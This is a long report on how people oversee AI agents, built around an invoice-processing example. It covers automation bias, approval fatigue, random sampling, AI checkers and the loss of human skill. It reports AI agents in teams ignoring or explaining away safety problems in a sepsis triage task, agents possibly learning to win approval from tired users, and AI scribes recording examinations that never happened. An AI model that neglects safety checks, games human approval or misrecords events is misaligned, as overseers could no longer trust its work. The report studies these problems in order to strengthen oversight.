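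*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect newer systems to do better. For an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract their results, and by late October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and in those the combination again did worse (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error of the 2024 and 2026 figures overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors.

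The comparison with the AI alone matters most for oversight, because the wholesaler already has an agent and wants to know what its reviewers add. But both meta-analyses mostly measure average performance, which may not reflect how much harm each error does.

### Explanations and confidence scores

The evidence is mixed on whether a machine's explanations help reviewers catch more errors. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though it notes that those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

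In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanation formats on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI help. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, accompanied by little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help.

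Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find its errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and about 31% of the time without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), and the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers considered only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Showing radiologists a list of diagnoses did harm, as they then accepted 80% of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations.

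In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not solve the problem.

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that an explanation reduces over-reliance if checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task oneself. For example, an invoice reviewer can check little in "Paid because the goods arrived", but can verify "Paid because the warehouse counted 12 pallets on 3 March" in a few seconds if it comes with a link to the record.

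Confidence scores are useful only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind in which the AI's confidence was fairly reliable, but people who saw its verdict and confidence together relied on the AI too much. The score worked better for deciding which statements people should judge. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate, and accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 of 1,918 statements on which the AI was least confident.

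### Judging first and using independent information

People may stay close to the first answer they see, so a firm could ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But judging first doesn't always improve results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult an AI system either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources (75%). The AI alone scored higher than any group of physicians, but not significantly.

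The trial also revealed that the AI can anchor on the physician's answer. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering that answer, but its opinions still showed signs of following it. A firm that wants two independent opinions should therefore also keep the reviewer's answer out of the agent's input.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. By recombining existing judgements, they estimated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person would have to decide between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

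The procedure is less suitable for catching a machine's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than giving people advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Its overall advantage came from the 77% of cases where the AI was right. A wholesaler that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes might be worse off using the procedure.

Reviewers are less likely to share an AI's mistakes if they have independent information. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who notices 80% of hazards working alongside an AI that notices 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4). If the AI also misses everything the person misses, they both miss 20%, and the AI adds nothing. When a forged supplier letter fools an AI agent, a reviewer who reads the same letter will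 probably be fooled too, unless they call the supplier on a number already on file.

Some errors are nearly impossible to detect without outside information. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. A colleague reading such a note would find nothing odd in it, but anyone who knew the consultation took place by telephone would see the error at once.

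Jain and colleagues found good reason to show people the evidence an AI gathers rather than its conclusions. Participants who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected were 79.3% accurate when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help, and they did no worse than people without help when it was wrong. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than people without help when the verdict was wrong. For the least certain statements, taking a majority vote among people who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

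In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. An aid that helps new reviewers may therefore need to be changed or removed as they improve.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested AI recommendations linked to highlighted passages in the original documents. Sixty-six law students checked debt cases that a court had decided without hearing from the debtor. Those with the AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for legal requirements that took a lot of searching through documents. Since no group received recommendations without the passages, the experiment can't show how much the passages contributed.

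A firm might also warn its reviewers about automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cautions that people may then overcorrect and become biased against the machine. Such a warning would lower the reviewers' criterion for flagging a decision without improving their sensitivity, so they would catch more errors but also flag more sound decisions. That would suit the second team of reviewers if missed errors are expensive, but calling the supplier would be much better.

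### Whether better models make review unnecessary

One objection to this effort is that it will soon be pointless because AI systems make fewer errors every year, and some evidence supports it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions that included reading long texts and detecting deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items. Combining their answers according to confidence improved on the model alone by 0.4 percentage points. On the hardest items, showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, not because they became significantly better at catching its errors. Experts might have done better, but a stronger model would presumably leave people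 less to correct.

The number of errors is only part of what matters, however. The loss also depends on how many of them reviewers catch and what each missed error costs:

daily loss = errors × (1 − H) × average cost of a missed error

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 20 errors a day that cost $500 each, and reviewers catch 60% of them. The errors they miss cost $4,000 a day. A more accurate agent makes only two errors a day, but these are subtle frauds that cost $3,000 each, and reviewers catch 10% of them. The missed errors then cost $5,400 a day, even though the agent makes 90% fewer errors.

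The same figures also partly support the objection. Review saved $6,000 a day with the old agent but only $600 with the new one, which may not cover the reviewers' wages. If the two remaining errors a day cost $500 each, missing both would cost $1,000, and the firm might sensibly stop reviewing every payment. Reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 5% would also flag about 100 sound decisions a day while looking for two wrong ones.

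Whether the remaining errors are harder to detect depends on the task. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked research papers written by AI. In the four papers that allowed a comparison between two AI systems, they found one wrong number among 559 entries but five overstated claims among 150. A reader can check a number against the data, but has to understand the study to see that a conclusion goes too far. The sample is small and excludes any errors the checkers missed.

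Better models therefore weaken the case for checking every decision in the same way, but not the case for checking those where a mistake would be expensive. The agent's confidence may be a poor guide to which decisions those are. Jain and colleagues found their AI's confidence useful, but in the experiment by Xu and colleagues the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The wholesaler can instead use its own records, which show how large a payment is and whether the bank account is new.

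## How much machine work a person can supervise

The wholesaler's records can show which payments most need a check, but its two reviewers have a limited number of minutes for checking. Allow each of them six useful hours a day, after meetings and breaks. If they divide those hours equally among the day's 2,000 invoices, each invoice gets:

2 × 6 × 3,600 ÷ 2,000 = 21.6 seconds

That is enough time to compare a total with a purchase order, but not to open the delivery record, read the supplier's letter and call someone about a new bank account. Most forged letters would probably still get through, even though the firm could truthfully tell an auditor that a person had looked at every invoice.

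### Checking fewer invoices for longer

The reviewers could instead spend 5 minutes on each of the 100 largest invoices, which takes 500 of their 720 minutes. In the other 220 minutes, they could spend 3 minutes each on about 73 of the remaining 1,900, picked at random, which would leave about 1,827 unreviewed.

If each of the agent's decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the day's random sample contains at least one error is:

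1 − 0.99⁷³ ≈ 52%

Over five days the sample grows to 365 invoices, and the chance rises to about 97%. The reviewers still have to recognise the errors. If they catch 60% of those they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 36% a day and 89% a week.

Even perfect reviewers would stop very few of the wrong payments this way. The 1,900 smaller invoices contain about 19 errors a day, and more than 18 of them fall outside the sample. But the sample can show that the agent has developed a fault. A normal week's sample contains three or four errors. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain about 18, too many to be explained by chance. A rise to 2% is harder to spot, because the week's sample would contain about seven errors, and it will contain seven or more in about one week in 13 even when the agent is working normally.

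A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few invoices. Suppose the agent misreads the invoices of one small supplier, which sends three a day. A week's sample has only about a 44% chance of including any of them. The reviewers could add some invoices from new suppliers, but they should count these separately, since the error rate among hand-picked invoices is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

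The accuracy of an error rate estimated from a random sample depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on the total number of invoices. If the wholesaler's business doubled to 4,000 invoices a day, 73 random checks would reveal a bad update about as quickly as before, but twice as many wrong payments would go out unseen. Two people can therefore monitor an agent's general performance at almost any volume, even when it makes far too many decisions for them to check individually.

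### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents already produce more than many of their users could read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, they used personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars and interviews with 17 employees.

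By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers added up the hours of helper agents running in parallel and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. Ten helpers running for one hour would count as ten hours, so the ratio doesn't mean that the agents did the work of six people.

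The researchers also estimated how long an employee would need just to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
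| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours. Much of this output is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but checking a contract or a program takes longer than reading it. Even if the engineers' figure is ten times too high, reading the output would still fill their working week.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The agents were also bad at showing which requests were urgent. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. A person therefore has to read every request to find out whether it is urgent.

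Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as writing instructions for groups of agents or building an agent to sort other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. These figures measure sessions, not working time, and come from an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats.

Critics have questioned the measures and motives behind Anthropic's research. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Dominguez has the least trust in the finding that engineers' commits (saved changes to code) rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Park notes that Anthropic released no raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) said of an earlier Anthropic study that the company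 has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors.

These doubts weaken the claims about productivity more than the finding about attention, which would hold even if the estimates were far off. Whether the unread output did any harm is a more serious question. Engineers removed or reversed agents' code no more often than code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison includes only the faults that somebody found.

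### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers now build agents makes good oversight harder. Many agents ask the user for permission before they take a risky step. This seems to direct her attention to where it is needed, but to judge a request properly she would have to remember the agent's plan, know what it has done so far and foresee what the next step might damage, while also trying to finish her task. Current interfaces give her little help with this, and the agent often waits until she answers. Clicking "approve" takes a second, and after many harmless requests she stops reading them.

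Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many actions in a row. It could affect even a careful person who understands the risks, because each quick approval is reasonable by itself.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves an agent's confident, easy-to-skim plan, and training counts her approval as a success, later versions of the agent may produce more such plans. The researchers cite evidence for parts of this loop, including a finding that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but their position paper doesn't measure the whole loop in a working agent.

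Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers set limits within which an agent needs no approval, and present finished work in batches so that the user can judge related actions together. Before a step with serious consequences, the software might prompt the user to say what evidence would change her mind. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and test reviewers with planted errors. They could also track how often reviewers overrule the agent, but planted errors are a better test, since a reviewer may overrule the agent less often simply because it has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge staff.

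Some of these remedies also take up reviewers' attention. If the wholesaler's reviewers had to spend 30 seconds answering a question about each of the 173 invoices they check a day, they would lose nearly an hour and a half, enough time for about 29 random checks. The firm should probably ask such questions only when a bank account changes.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way users learned to judge search results may not carry over to agents, because a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from beginners, but Anthropic's data don't show whether they prevent more harm.

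### What developers check

Developers who supervise coding agents have to check both the code and what the agent does while writing it. The agent might run a command that deletes data or open a file of passwords, and these actions may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both kinds of checking. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

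Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger did not go along with closer checking. The survey can't show why, but perhaps people who use agents heavily hear of more incidents and also face more requests.

The respondents described their own habits and were not a representative sample of developers. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. "At least one type" of action is also an easy threshold to meet, since that type may be one that is usually harmless.

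Most respondents to a survey by Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Bounds and reversibility save attention directly, because a developer doesn't need to approve an action the agent cannot take and can check a reversible action afterwards.

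*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers oversee an agent not only by answering its requests but also by configuring it, planning its work and verifying the results. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save hours, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

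### Enough time, but little reason to care

Reviewers may lose interest even when they have enough time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant as part of their jobs. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

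The tutors mostly found the workload manageable, but they disliked its repetitiveness and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One described the task as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, receive comments on their feedback and message students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier feedback. Tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing, and nearly all rated their sense of mastery higher than before. But they remained unsure whether their work had any effect, which Faas and colleagues regard as a fault in the oversight arrangement that no interface can fix. Because the study had eight participants, no comparison group and only about three weeks of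 the new software, it is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring the benefit of each feature.

Tutors valued the filter because it let them choose the most stimulating conversations, but conversations chosen this way are not a random sample, which is a drawback for a firm that relies on sampling. The wholesaler could let its reviewers choose some invoices and assign the others at random. It could also tell them each week what changes their findings had led to, such as a new rule for duplicate bills.

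### AI systems that check other AI systems

A firm can help its reviewers cover more work by having another AI system make the first check. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegated review to agents more than any other part of supervision. In one arrangement, an "advisor" agent criticised an "implementer" agent's code and sent it back until no faults remained. Some developers then reviewed the work themselves, because people and agents caught different kinds of errors.

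Suppose the wholesaler adds a second agent that catches 16 of the first one's 20 daily errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct decisions, or about 40. The reviewers then have 56 flagged invoices to examine. At 5 minutes each, these take 280 minutes, less than half their time.

Both agents missed the four remaining errors, so these are more likely to involve a convincing forged letter than a mistyped total. They are also harder to find by sampling. If the reviewers spent all their other time randomly checking unflagged invoices, they could examine about 146 a day, and that sample would contain one of the four errors on only about one day in four. The two agents may also make more of their errors on the same invoices after an update, particularly if they run on the same model. The second agent, like a human reviewer, would do better with independent evidence, such as the bank's record of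 who owns an account.

Dividing work among agents can also leave a check undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

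The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between missing more cases and spending more money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, that would cost an average of $1,445. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps, and Mythos Preview had the smallest on another task.

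Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the difference. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, this was fairly reliable for three of the five models. When the project manager also wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements, results across all the models returned to the level of single agents. The lead had both the duty to examine the whole system and the power to correct it, which the overlapping overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example lacked.

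The safety lead was an AI agent, so the experiment doesn't show what a human lead would achieve. It also doesn't show whether a team that mixed different models would do better. For the wholesaler, it suggests that if separate agents read invoices, match deliveries and send payments, one agent should be assigned to check that the right supplier gets the right amount, and a reviewer should be able to see whether it made that check.

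### Judgements that stay with people

The hospital has to decide how many missed sepsis cases it should accept to save money, and it should know that these two goals conflict before software makes that choice. Better checking would not have told the agents what number to accept. The tutors had the same problem on a smaller scale, giving the assistant contradictory feedback because nobody had told them exactly how it should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team or another responsible body must set the standard.

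Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* did some of the supervision themselves to maintain their understanding of the work. An AI checker could save them that time, but someone who no longer understands the work can't judge whether the checker is checking it properly.

The wholesaler's manager has to decide how many errors in the weekly sample should stop the agent. If the reviewers recognise every error they see, a limit of seven would stop an agent with a normal error rate needlessly about four times a year. If its error rate doubled, the same limit would stop it in about 60% of weeks. A limit of ten would cause a needless stop only once every four or five years, but would stop the agent in only about 20% of weeks if its error rate doubled. An AI system can calculate these figures, but the manager has to decide whether late payments to honest suppliers are worse than a few more weeks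 of undetected errors.

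## Keeping the skill to judge and take over

When a bad weekly sample leads the manager to stop the agent, the wholesaler's two reviewers have to handle the invoices themselves. They were invoice clerks before the wholesaler started using the agent, but they have not matched a bill with a delivery from scratch for two years, and whoever replaces them may never have done it.

### The ironies of automation

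In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including handling faults. An operator who only watches the machine gets no practice running the process, so their skills fade. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and then they need more skill than normal running demands.

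Bainbridge supported this with studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot the target in both directions. She reasoned that a former expert who had spent years monitoring might overshoot too. They would also struggle to tell whether a strange reading came from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

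Operators find it harder to keep their skills as automation improves. Those who handle several alarms a day get plenty of practice, but those who have to step in only once a year get almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

Her argument applies only where the firm relies on a person to take over. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built.

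### Fading, never learning and losing track

A reviewer who once matched invoices as a clerk may need only a few days' practice to do it quickly again, but a successor who never did the work would have to learn it from scratch. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

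Even a well-practised reviewer may lack situation awareness, which means understanding what is happening at the moment. Suppose she takes over when the agent has 40 disputed invoices open and has promised one supplier payment by Friday. A clerk who had handled those disputes would know this, but the reviewer might pay a bill that the agent has already asked the supplier to replace. A list of open disputes and half an hour to read it might prevent that mistake, while more practice at matching invoices would not. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

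Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a warehouse's records deteriorate, the agent may send more and more queries to suppliers while the number of invoices paid each day stays normal. By the time that number falls, the reviewer has a large backlog and doesn't know when the trouble started.

### Endoscopists after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using such software. Experienced endoscopists found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

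The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot polyps or had got used to waiting for the software to mark them.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

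| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Once they stopped using the software, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Six of the 13 did worse than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

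These results conflict less with the Polish ones than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish fall of six. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which may have hidden a loss of skill.

The studies also differed in timing, as Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital giving up its software permanently than for one whose software failed suddenly, because doctors facing a sudden failure would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

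Learning with the software might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reported that those who had trained with AI performed better afterwards. With so few people and no random assignment, the difference may be due to the doctors themselves rather than their training.

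### Programmers learning with AI

Polyp-detection software leaves the doctor to steer the instrument and inspect the bowel, but a coding assistant can do the whole task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how such an assistant affects learning by randomly assigning 52 programmers to do two small tasks with or without one. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to all of them. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

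Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, which is much of what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by having to fix them.

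Participants were randomly assigned, so this is good evidence that access to the assistant reduced what they learned during the session. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The experiment also didn't test whether existing skills fade, since nobody knew the library beforehand. Anthropic's published summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so beginners might be affected differently.

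Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven wrote the code themselves and asked it only about concepts, and they averaged 65%, almost as much as the unaided group. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so perhaps the more capable or curious ones asked more questions.

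Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two supervised contests that prohibit AI. The results are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and excluded those who used it instead of practice. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same work with AI's help, so a manager may not be able to tell them apart by their finished work. A firm that judges trainees only on AI-assisted work might promote someone who can't check it.

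Evidence from ordinary workplaces is largely self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. A security engineer recalled a solution from the company's Claude model that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger only someone with experience would have recognised. The study did not test whether anyone's skills had declined.

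### Where the next experts come from

One interviewee regretted that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". Junior people's share of Anthropic's technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes at length from the workforce study by Wilmers and colleagues. Around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a reason in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

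A falling share of juniors among technical hires need not mean fewer juniors. Anthropic tripled in size within a year and still hires more technical staff than it used to. A company that hires 100 technical people one year and 300 the next would hire 27 juniors each year if their share fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic may also not be representative of other companies. In July, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Fortune, 2026).

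Still, the intuition that Clark values presumably comes from years of junior work somewhere. A company that hires mainly experienced people relies on training that other employers paid for, and if most companies do the same, the supply of experts eventually shrinks. Suppose an industry has 1,000 experts, 40 of them retire each year, and training a replacement takes five years. If every firm stops taking on trainees, those already in training keep the number steady for five years. Then it falls by 40 a year. Even if the firms resume training at the first drop, the new experts won't be ready for another five years, and by then the industry will have lost about 200, a fifth of the total.

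The industry may need fewer experts by then, in which case it will have saved several years of trainees' wages. But if it needs more experts than it has trained, it can't make up the shortage quickly. A single firm has little reason to prevent such a shortage, because the trainees it pays for may leave for a competitor.

Poor data make the problem easy to miss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that statistics on AI adoption capture people's use of existing skills far better than their acquisition of new ones. The paper does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Anthropic's staff benefit from share ownership, a system for identifying jobs at risk, and moves into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of these directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

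### Skills that nobody misses

The wholesaler's reviewers don't need to be able to do everything the agent does. People have given up many skills without regret. Few accountants can add a long column of figures in their heads, and hardly anyone thinks their accounts are worse for it.

A firm needs a way to decide which skills to keep. A skill matters for control when the fallback plan or the review relies on it. Doing long sums in your head meets neither condition, because a second calculator can replace a broken one and check its answers better than a person can. When Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz, they similarly left out questions on writing code, because a web search or an AI can easily correct syntax mistakes. They tested the understanding that people need to judge AI-written code.

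The wholesaler's review relies on recognising a forged letter and knowing which delivery records to distrust, so the reviewers must keep both skills. They probably don't need to remember how to word a polite query to a supplier, since a template would do.

If processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes, the two reviewers can get through only 120 of the day's 2,000 invoices in their 12 useful hours, so no amount of practice would enable them to replace the agent. A realistic fallback plan would rely on them to pick out the invoices that can't wait, hold others for as long as the contracts allow, and show temporary clerks how to process the rest. A reviewer who has never processed an invoice would struggle to teach the clerks.

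Skills also depend on each other, which makes the test harder to apply. A clerk learns what a suspicious delivery record looks like by matching thousands of ordinary ones. The wholesaler may not need anyone to do the routine matching, but it does need reviewers who can spot suspicious records, and they learned to do that through routine matching.

### Practice, rotation, simulation and training posts

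Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night without permission unless managers were there. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI.

If the two reviewers each spent two hours a week processing invoices from scratch, they would have time for about 80 fewer of the week's 365 random checks. But they would process about 40 invoices in that time. If they chose those invoices at random and looked at the agent's decisions only afterwards, comparing the results would also check the agent's work, and more independently than usual. The net loss would therefore be modest, at about 40 checks a week.

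Rotation gives people longer spells of unaided work by moving them between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The wholesaler might have its reviewers take turns handling one group of suppliers unaided. It would have to accept slower processing and the reviewers' mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation, like unaided practice, as an untested remedy. The Norwegian trial weakly supports rotation, since it found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using the software.

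Aviation offers some evidence on what to practise. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both manual and mental skills to suffer, but these pilots had kept their manual skills better than she feared. That is little comfort for invoice reviewers, whose work is nearly all judgement. However, the study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it can't establish that automation caused the weaknesses.

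Simulators let people practise for emergencies. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach people how a process behaves, but that they needed a realistic, and therefore expensive, one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The wholesaler needs only the simple kind. It could use old invoices with known answers, including some past frauds, and spend one morning every three months working as if the agent had stopped. This drill would also show how long a reviewer takes to work out what the agent has left unfinished. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

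A firm with no trainees needs a protected training post, a job it keeps for a beginner even though software could do much of the work. This is probably the most expensive remedy, because the firm pays a salary, gives up some of an experienced reviewer's time and may lose the trainee after training. The evidence for it is indirect. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that the trainee should attempt a case before asking the AI, or at least question its answer, and Yao's results support occasional tests without AI. The post must also include real cases, since Bainbridge warned that people understand and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom.

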